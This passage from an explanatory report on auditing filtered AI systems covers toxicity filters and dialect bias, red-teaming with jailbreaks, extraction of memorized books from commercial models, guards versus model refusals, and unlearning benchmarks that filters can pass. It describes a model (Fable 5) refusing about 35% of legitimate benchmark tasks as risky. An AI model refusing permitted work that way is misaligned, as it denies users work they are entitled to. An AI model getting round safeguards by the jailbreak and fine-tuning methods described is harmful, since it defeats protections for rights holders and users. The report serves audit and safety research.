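
The scores from the output filter's own classifier also matched human ratings better than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.62 on filtered outputs and 0.59 on unfiltered ones. This is probably because the filter always delivered an output. When all four attempts failed, it delivered the least toxic one, so the filtered outputs still included toxic text for the classifier to detect.

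### Why the remaining alarms are mostly false

These false alarms reflect the loss of precision described earlier. Filtering removes the toxic text that a classifier recognizes but leaves most of the harmless text that it wrongly flags. The score doesn't include toxic text that the classifier misses, so it can fall almost to zero while that text remains as common as before. In the DeepMind experiment, Perspective may have missed some of the same toxic text as the output filter, because both classifiers were trained on people's ratings of online comments.

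The mistakes accumulate with heavier filtering, as words for groups of people show. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. The share for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. An operator who kept lowering the score would remove more and more harmless text, some of it only because it mentioned gay people.

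The classifier's misses are harder to study because its scores don't identify them. Hartmann and colleagues collected examples from research on Perspective. Perspective systematically missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. It also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. An insult at the end of a long reply could therefore get past a filter that used Perspective, and an audit that used Perspective would miss it too.

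### Costs for particular groups

The strictest data filter made the model about as bad at predicting text in general as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Perplexity rose by about 19% on the documents least likely to be toxic, but roughly 2.5-fold on those most likely to be. An auditor who can read token probabilities could use this difference to detect that a developer had filtered the training data.

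Some of the text that became harder to predict was harmless. Perspective gave tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in what the researchers call White Aligned English. It scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White Aligned English tweets. A filter based on these scores removes a larger share of African American English, which is already rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

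Before filtering, the DeepMind model's perplexity was about 252 on the African American English tweets and 118 on the others, and filtering widened the gap. The model had predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering it predicted text about female actors less well. Among the ethnic groups studied, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most. The filtering thresholds were much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 recommended for moderating comments, so a milder filter might harm these groups less.

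The automatic score was also misleading about how the model responded to African American English. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of tweets in that dialect and 14% of the others. Human raters found similar toxicity in both groups, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 continuations per group, too few to detect a small difference, but their ratings did not support the gap in the automatic scores.

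Training on filtered data also made toxicity slightly harder to detect. A toxicity classifier that read the model's activations had an F1 score of 0.78 on the original model and 0.73 on the one trained on the most heavily filtered data. A model that has seen less toxic text seems to represent it slightly less clearly, which is a disadvantage for monitors that read activations.

### How perplexity can hide a biased filter

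An auditor might look for bias in a filtered system by calculating how well the whole system, including its output filter, predicts text about each group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this test can miss even extreme bias. Suppose the model generates a text $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$, which is never below some small number $\epsilon$. If the filter rejects a text, the model tries again. The system then delivers $x$ with probability

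$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z} \ge \epsilon\, p(x),$$

where $Z$ is the share of all generated texts that the filter accepts. Since $Z$ can't exceed 1, dividing by it can't make the result smaller. For a text of $n$ tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity therefore rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$.

Suppose a filter accepts almost everything but lets through an article about a female actor only once in 100 million attempts. For a 500-token article, the limit on the increase in log perplexity is $18.4/500$, or about 0.037, so perplexity rises by less than 4%. The increase is small because the penalty applies once per article and perplexity spreads it over all 500 tokens. A small gap in perplexity between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

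### Toxicity measures in 2025 and 2026

Research on making models less toxic still relies mainly on automatic scores. In *UniDetox* (2025), Lu, Isonuma and colleagues trained models on synthetic text designed to make them less toxic. They measured toxicity with the same two-part method as the 2021 experiment, using 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and a threshold of 0.5, but replaced Perspective with Detoxify, an open classifier. For Llama 2 7B, the chance of at least one high-scoring continuation fell from 58% to 29% on the kinds of prejudice the method targeted. The main measures included no human ratings. An appendix adds scores from Perspective, but this is a weak check because Detoxify was trained on datasets from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

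The paper also used perplexity to measure fluency. Under the stronger of two settings, the perplexity of Llama 2's output improved from 8.56 to 7.70, but the ratio of distinct words to text length fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The output had become more repetitive, which by itself lowers perplexity.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses the same Detoxify measures, and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses Perspective. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports automatic toxicity scores on two sets of prompts, along with perplexity, fluency and consistency. These scores are an easy way to compare methods, but the 2021 results suggest that small differences near zero may mean little unless people read some of the flagged texts.

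Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. It gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the shutdown. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective or use it to score new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a record of those scores will remain.

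Repeating a measurement was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier, sometimes without announcing it. When researchers rescored the same prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used benchmark. An auditor who compared a model's old score with a new one could have mistaken an update to Perspective for an improvement in the model.

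The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. Detoxify covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name customers use. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models with public weights, let users write their own definition of harmful content, so two audits that use the same model may measure different things.

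General-purpose language models can also judge toxicity, but they have the same problem with dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Eighteen of the models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about 9 percentage points.

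### Bias that no single reply reveals

A toxicity classifier scores one text at a time, but discrimination may show up only when outputs are compared. A polite recommendation to hire someone as a secretary contains nothing toxic, even if the model recommends similar applicants of another race for executive jobs. Several studies have found that such bias can persist in a model after post-training removes its openly racist statements, though these studies did not examine filters.

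*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly, then rated the most strongly associated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

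| Model | Asked about African Americans directly | Given text in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, without training on human feedback | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, with training on human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The direct associations became much more positive, while the small change in the indirect ones could be chance. GPT-3.5 is also a later model, so human feedback may not be the only cause of the difference. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as having committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These were artificial tests, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*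 (2026) cautions that associations like those in the table don't translate directly into decisions in practice.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast using only models' replies. On one standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information to single out a member of a group. But when the researchers asked eight models to match words with groups, the models showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". The models also made biased choices in everyday scenarios, such as giving a man the workshop on management and a woman the one on weddings. They refused to answer in only about 20% of these scenarios.

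A filter would have caught very little of the stereotyping in GPT-4's replies. In their supplement, Bai and colleagues ran the replies through a moderation tool that checks for categories such as hate and harassment. On the word-matching task, it flagged no replies for 18 of the 21 stereotypes, and its highest rate was 16.7%, for Islam. For the final decisions, it flagged replies on only one stereotype, at a rate of 3.1%.

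*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the contrast. Post-trained models were less likely than others to represent race in their early layers when a word such as "black" could refer to either a race or a color. The researchers suggest that this keeps the models' safeguards from activating.

Developers may also correct the kinds of bias that auditors check most often. All 19 of Törnberg's models favored applicants with typically Black names over otherwise identical applicants with typically white names. But they also all rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of the same text in standard English. An audit that changed only the names would have found no discrimination against Black applicants.

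### What users gain

A fall in visible toxicity benefits users, whatever its effect on an audit. In the DeepMind experiment, the model with the strictest data filter was less toxic by both human ratings and Perspective scores. For prompts in African American English, the average human rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02. Reading toxic text is unpleasant, and most of the annotators said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without such text.

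An operator can keep a filter to protect users and still give auditors a sample of raw outputs, so removing the filter to let auditors count more insults would make little sense. The filter would still disadvantage people whose harmless text it blocks, and auditors can measure that effect only if they check false alarms separately for each dialect and group.

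## Red-teaming a filtered system

People who red-team a system try to make it fail, and they change their approach when an attempt doesn't work. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a forbidden output. For a filtered system, that figure does not separate what the system delivers, what the model would write without the filter, and which component stopped the failed attempts.

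Suppose testers make the same 1,000 attempts on two systems, each consisting of a model and an output filter.

| Result of the attempt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 950 | 100 |
| The model complies, but the filter blocks its reply | 40 | 890 |
| A harmful reply reaches the tester | 10 | 10 |

Both systems have an attack success rate of 1%. If the filters stopped working, 50 attempts would succeed on system A and 900 on system B. Testers who see only delivered output can't tell the two systems apart unless the filter's message differs from the model's own refusals. Each operator could fill in its whole column from its logs.

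### Recovering books from four commercial systems

*Extracting books from production language models* describes a test of commercial systems on 13 books, run in August and September 2025 on models that are no longer current. One of the books was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost completely. The only part of the book the researchers supplied was a short excerpt from the opening, so long matching passages must have come from the model. For two of the systems, they first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards.

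| Model in the system | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

Even when researchers report using no jailbreak, a filter may have blocked some replies. Gemini's RECITATION check stopped some in early trials, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings until it interfered less.

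The third column gives near-verbatim recall, a measure that tolerates small differences but ignores short matches. Software finds the runs of words that the book and the output share in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages if no more than ten words separate them, and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The score is

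$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining passages}}{\text{words in the book}}.$$

If a system copies 60 words, changes one and copies another 50, the passage adds 110 words to the total, though the first 60 alone would add nothing. The measure also counts near-copies that get past a filter like MemFree. A 200-word passage with every tenth word replaced would add 180 words, because the gaps between copied words are so short.

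The score is conservative, since it leaves out passages that appear in the wrong order. It also leaves out imitation, so GPT-4.1 scored zero when asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, even though it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

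*Harry Potter* was among the most successful cases. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, though even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words. The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude, including two still in copyright.

The researchers explicitly decline to rank the systems in the table. They tuned the settings separately for each system to recover as much text as possible, used a jailbreak on only two, and mostly reported a single run per book. With Gemini, changing just two settings made a large difference to the share of *Harry Potter* they recovered. A fair comparison would need many more books and the same conditions for every system.

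It is also unclear from the figures why a system did well or badly. GPT-4.1's 4.0% could mean that the model had memorized little of the book, that its training made it refuse, or that a filter intervened. The researchers saw only delivered output, so they couldn't distinguish these explanations directly. In the main run, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive attempt, which used more text from the books, gave a partial answer. It recovered more from GPT-4.1, so the original figures had understated what the model had memorized.

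### Who refused?

An evaluator who runs the whole system can answer the third question with little extra work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems with a guard, a classifier that reads each request before the model does. If the guard flags a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never runs, so each refusal comes from either the guard or the model, never both. Testers who have stored the replies can count the guard's blocks by searching for its message, then count the model's refusals among the rest, without sending any new requests.

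The researchers did this for WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two openly available models that accept text and images. They sent 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the guard read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
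| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A typical results table would describe all three settings as the same guard and models tested on the same set of harmful requests. But in the first setting the guard did nothing, because the images containing the requests never reached it. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this result, since the guard also blocked none of the harmless requests sent as images.

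The 99% figure can't occur in deployment, because a real guard doesn't have the undisguised request. It can easily occur in an evaluation, because test datasets often store the original request next to the disguised version, and a program can pass the wrong one to the guard. In the tests, this mistake lowered the attack success rate to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. Another defense has the model recheck its own answer. Its largest apparent benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, which could be chance, when the defense read only what an attacker would send. Zhang and colleagues found the same hazard in other published testing software, but found no published result that it had demonstrably inflated.

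Two systems can look about equally safe for different reasons. When the requests were in images, one model paired with a guard that reads images refused 100 of 100, and the same model with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100. The image-reading guard was responsible for 99 of the 100 refusals, but the model itself made all 91 refusals in the text-only setup. The difference between the guards was obvious with Pixtral 12B, a less cautious model, which complied with 60% of the harmful requests with no guard, 59% or 61% with a text-only guard, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

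A guard's share of the refusals can overstate its benefit, because it may block attacks that would have failed anyway. In the realistic setting with disguised text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 attacks out of 100, but the number of successful attacks fell by only 9 to 20. Measuring the benefit requires a second run without the guard. But an output filter acts after the model has replied, so an operator who stores the raw output can see exactly what each block prevented.

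*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for simulated household robots. Its guards check instructions, plans or movements rather than text output, but the results can be counted the same way. Without a guard, attacks on a robot controlled by GPT-4o caused the intended harm 47.7% of the time, averaged over five kinds of attack.

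| Guard | Attacks in which it intervened | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction as text | 60.0% | 20.1% |
| RoboGuard, checking the robot's plan | 18.0% | 23.9% |

Llama Guard intervened more than three times as often as RoboGuard, but the final harm rates differed by less than four percentage points. Many of Llama Guard's interventions must have stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. With RoboGuard, harm fell by almost 24 percentage points although the guard intervened in only 18% of attacks, so its interventions can't explain the whole drop. Chance differences between runs or a change in how the robot planned may account for the rest. Readers can see this discrepancy only if a report gives both rates, and the intervention rate alone would have made RoboGuard look almost useless.

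All these figures need a matching test on harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best-scoring configuration of Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

### What a failed attack rules out

If testers make $n$ independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is about $3/n$, as with any count of zero. For 1,000 attempts, that is 0.3%, which sounds reassuring. But an attacker with a 0.3% chance per attempt who also tries 1,000 times will succeed at least once with probability

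$$1-(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 95\%.$$

The result is the same for any large $n$. After a failed campaign, testers therefore can't rule out that another campaign of the same size would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes $B$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need $3/n$ to be no more than about $0.051/B$, which takes roughly $58B$ failures in a row. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that means roughly 58,000 failures.

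Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker is no better than the testers and learns nothing from earlier attempts. If the attacker knows a method that the testers never tried, the number of failures is no evidence of how well that method would work.

The book experiments show how much the number of attempts matters. With *Harry Potter*, the first 5,178 automated attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1 failed and the next one worked. Testers who had stopped at 5,000 would have reported that the system resisted every attempt. GPT-4.1 also sometimes fulfilled a request it had refused earlier, so a single refusal is weak evidence of how it will respond even to the same request.

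A useful report of a negative result states how many attempts the testers made, what kinds of attack they used, how much time and money they spent, and what access they had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This wording appropriately presents the finding as the outcome of a search, and how reassuring it is depends on who searched and for how long.

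Testers can also report how much effort a successful attack took, which avoids the problem of interpreting a zero. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, could bypass the safeguards of every system it examined, although the level of protection varied between companies. Pass-or-fail grades would not have shown that variation.

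Effort matters for interpreting successes too. Recovering nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120 in usage fees, far more than buying the book, so few people would do it to avoid paying for a copy. The Gemini run cost $2.44. These costs don't affect what the experiment shows about memorization, because no amount of spending could extract a book the model hadn't memorized.

### Switching the safeguards off

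Testers can run a system with and without its safeguards to find out both what the system delivers and what its model would write. They first have to establish what "without safeguards" means, because developers use the phrase for at least two different things.

Testing with only the output filter off shows what users would receive if the filter failed, including the model's own refusals. Some developers also keep a "helpful-only" version, a different model with its own weights, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testing that version is a better way to find out what an attacker could do after defeating every safeguard, but it would greatly overstate how often the released model writes something harmful when only the filter fails. In the example at the start of this section, a helpful-only version of system A's model might comply with nearly all 1,000 requests,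 while the released model complies with 50.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic notes which of the two it tested in each evaluation. However, the system card describes Mythos as having "more permissive" safeguards in one place and no safeguards in another, so it isn't clear exactly what was switched off.

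Test results can depend heavily on which version is tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported cybersecurity tests of the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable's safeguards detected a risky request, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable therefore scored about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored far higher. An outside tester with access only to Fable would have measured Opus 4.8's skills instead of Fable's.

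*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers soon ran into this problem on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because it treated science questions as risky, and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the reply. The testers noticed and reported results both for the tasks Fable had done alone and for those in which Opus had helped. If they had looked only at the replies, they would have attributed some of Opus's work to Fable.

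These switches were much rarer in ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of Fable sessions had none. Sessions and test tasks are different units, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the benchmark contained far more of the questions that trigger the safeguards.

Testing a helpful-only version of a model separates what the model can do from what it is willing to do. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one by itself, and the released model refused to try. If someone found a way around the refusals, only the helpful-only result would still be reassuring. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, however, scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk.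 The company called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and no longer distinguished well between capable models.

With a fixed set of prompts, testers can directly compare results with the filter on and off, ideally by using a detect-only mode so that the filter classifies the same raw outputs they examine. Red-teaming is harder to compare because attackers adapt. Attacks developed with the filter off only have to get past the model, and their outputs aren't designed to evade the filter. The share of these attacks that the filter catches will therefore tend to overstate its recall against people who can see when it blocks them. Testers need a separate campaign with the filter on, with the same time and budget as the one with it off.

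### Testing the system or the model

The main argument for testing complete systems is that people use the complete system rather than the model alone. A model that often writes harmful text may do little damage behind a good filter, so a test of the model alone would exaggerate the danger to users. A system-level test also includes parts that a model-level test leaves out, such as the system prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

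*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* values black-box results for reflecting how a system behaves in practice, but they hold only for the prompts the auditor tried, on the day they tried them. The difference between Fable's results on Agents' Last Exam and in ordinary sessions shows how unrepresentative test prompts can be, and the same prompts might produce different results a few months later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anyone who repeated the June benchmark after that update would have been testing a different system, even though its name hadn't changed.

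This is also the main reason to test models. Companies adjust their filters, filters fail, and one model may serve many products with different safeguards. The claude.ai result doesn't apply to a business that uses the same model with its own system prompt. A model-level result remains valid across all of these products until the developer changes the weights, although it can't tell anyone how well a particular product protects its users. (Whether further training can bring back suppressed behavior is a separate question.)

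Casper and colleagues add that outside testing alone can mislead even an honest auditor. A developer who knows which prompts an auditor will use can change the system's replies to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, and that rigorous audits need access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer built it. The paper quotes a contrasting view from Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing.

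Whether testers should leave the filter on depends on the purpose of the test. They should leave it on to estimate how many users will see copied text this month, but turn it off if a company wants to publish the model's weights or give the model to a new customer with different safeguards. The AI Security Institute's five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse similarly begins with developers stating clearly what the safeguards must achieve. Without that statement, a tester can't decide whether a 1% attack success rate is good enough.

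### What access auditors can expect

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of leading companies' models had relied mainly on black-box access. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, has since set out more ambitious expectations. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

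Companies that sign the code agree to test how well their safeguards work, including against deliberate attacks, and to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Under the code, their evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and where appropriate to activations, token probabilities and the model's written reasoning. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Teams should also have enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, which was the difficulty with Fable 5.

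The same access rules apply to independent evaluators. Companies must normally appoint some before release, unless the new model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. After release, a company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to both the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take legal action against them for testing or publishing in good faith, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

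These provisions would let an evaluator answer the first two questions from the start of this section. They don't explicitly require the company to share its block log or report which component refused each request. The company could also meet the requirement for access to the least protected version by providing a helpful-only version instead of the released model with its filter off.

Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers the code, and that outside experts test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. But the code focuses on large-scale dangers. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Copied text isn't one of them, so a novelist who wants to know whether a chatbot's model contains their book can't rely on the code for access and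 will usually have to test the filtered product or go to court.

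## Tests that tell a hidden problem from a removed one

When a publisher asks a company to delete a book from its chatbot, the company can try to remove the book from the model or stop the system from showing it. Users may notice no difference, but a filter works only until someone switches it off, and further training can undo suppression inside a model. To claim removal, a developer needs a test that an unchanged model with a filter would fail.

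### Benchmarks that a filter can pass

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that the main scores of three popular unlearning benchmarks didn't distinguish between hiding unwanted material and removing it. They added simple instructions and filters to models whose weights still held the material, then scored these additions as if they were unlearning methods.

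The "Who's Harry Potter" benchmark asks 300 questions about the novels, and GPT-4 rates each answer's familiarity with them from 0 to 5. A short instruction to answer without any knowledge of the books halved Llama 2 7B's score. Twenty steps of training against the books lowered it further. The instruction worked better on larger models, and with it Llama 2 13B scored lower than the 20-step version of the 7B model. But the instruction also cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of training lowered it only to 56%.

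TOFU, the second benchmark, uses a model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and developers have to make it forget some of those authors. The instruction had no effect here, so Thaker and colleagues tried output filters. The table shows their results when the system had to forget 20 authors.

| Output filter | Questions about forgotten authors that it blocked | Questions about other authors that the system answered correctly |
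|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer concerns a listed author | 92% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked the same question | 92.5% | 21% |
| Classifier trained on TOFU | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the authors' names | 92% | 100% |

The name search did so well because nearly every question concerns exactly one named author. It doesn't count as forgetting, since the model behind it had generally memorized the original answers word for word. The Llama 2 filter blocked the answers it was meant to block mostly by blocking everything, which is why the table needs the last column.

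WMDP, the third benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Each answer is a single letter, which gives an output filter nothing to examine, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead and told the model to answer the flagged ones incorrectly. They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights. Random guessing scores 25%. MMLU measures general knowledge.

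| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |

The filter was much weaker than RMU on biology, so the case against the benchmarks is clearest for TOFU. TOFU includes a stricter test, which compares the model's scores with those of a model retrained without data about the forgotten authors. Thaker and colleagues expected their filters to fail this test, but argued that it may be stricter than necessary because someone who can only use the product can't compare it with the retrained model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, similarly treats suppression as the more practical goal, since thorough removal is hard to guarantee and may require changing all of a model's weights. These are reasonable arguments for using filters,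 but they don't justify describing filtering as removal.

Researchers still use these benchmarks in ways that a filter can pass. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a filter that turns deletion requests into written rules and refuses questions that match them. With the Qwen3-14B model, it refused between 94% and 96% of WMDP questions and only 3% of MMLU questions. This refusal rate depends entirely on the filter. In the filter tests on TOFU, Pan and Wang used models that had never learned about the invented authors, and the system refused at least 92.5% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, so it could get a high forgetting score with a model that had nothing to forget. Pan and Wang state that their method leaves the weights unchanged. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", describes methods of this kind as external filters.

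CleanSlate, a newer benchmark, comes closer to what an auditor needs. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) designed it in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* for requests that a model stop reproducing a song or book. It measures how easily the text can be extracted from each model. If testers calculate this from the model's own probabilities, a filter on finished text can't improve the score, but training that only makes the text less likely could still improve it. The measure therefore would not distinguish text suppressed in the weights from text removed from them.

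### Bringing back suppressed books

Testers can look for suppression in the weights by training the model a little more on something else. If it then recites a book that was in neither the new training data nor the prompt, the text must already have been in the model.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand scene summaries into full passages, using novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave each model scene summaries from 51 books by 32 other authors. In separate tests, they trained and tested on different books by the same author, which brought the total to 81 test books. Newer models have since replaced all three.

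They measured the results with book coverage. Software finds every run of at least five words that a reply shares with the book. It removes words that belong to phrases of five or more words already in the prompt, and keeps what remains only if it is still at least five words long. After combining the matches from 100 replies per scene, it calculates

$$\text{coverage} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words of the book inside at least one match}}{\text{words in the book}}.$$

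This differs from the coverage that Cooper and colleagues calculated from probabilities, because it counts text that the model actually wrote.

Five-word matches are common, so a low score is little evidence of memorization. Pairs of unrelated books had an average coverage of 0.90, and replies written for one book had an average coverage of 11.10 when compared with another. Before further training, GPT-4o's average over the 81 books was 7.36, and none of its replies contained a matching passage longer than 26 words. An auditor who tested only this version of the model would have found no evidence of memorization.

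After the three models were trained on Murakami, their outputs covered an average of 48.5% of the other authors' books, but more than three-quarters of those words were in matches of only five to nine words, some of which would occur by chance. The long passages are much stronger evidence. GPT-4o reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in one reply, and passages of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*.

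The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published both the base model and the version it trained to follow instructions. The base model's coverage reached 92.0, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned version's coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5, depending on the book. Further training on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3. Coverage of two French novels followed the same pattern, although the further training was entirely in English.

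The scores after instruction tuning range from about the average expected by chance to roughly three standard deviations above it, so some recitation may have survived the tuning. The recovered scores are minimums, since other training data or more attempts might bring back more text.

Outsiders can run this test on some commercial systems. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini through services the companies sell, without access to the weights. But the output filter may still be on, as it was with Gemini. On *The Hunger Games*, Gemini's coverage was 67.0, between DeepSeek's 57.2 and GPT-4o's 79.2, but its longest passage was only 76 words, compared with 305 for DeepSeek and 467 for GPT-4o. Results for *The Kite Runner* were similar. A filter that stops long recitations would be expected to produce this pattern, because matches from many short or partial replies can still add up to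 high coverage. The filter was inconsistent, though. Gemini's longest passage from *Sapiens* was 445 words, the longest of the three models, even though the filter had blocked other replies that recited the book.

### Did the further training teach the text?

A model can learn text during further training, so reciting it afterward doesn't alone show that the model contained it before. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that their models did. The Murakami novels don't contain hundreds of consecutive words from *The Hunger Games*, so the models can't have learned those passages from them. The base Llama model could also recite the books before any instruction tuning or further training.

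The summaries are a more plausible source of leakage, because they keep the characters' names and the order of events. Removing phrases that also occur in the prompt deals with direct copying. How much wording a summary shared with its scene also barely predicted how much the model recited, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08 over all the tests. The models often recited passages from the wrong scene too, and a summary of one scene couldn't easily supply the exact words of another. For GPT-4o, 40% of the distinct matches longer than 20 words came from parts of the book that the prompt hadn't summarized.

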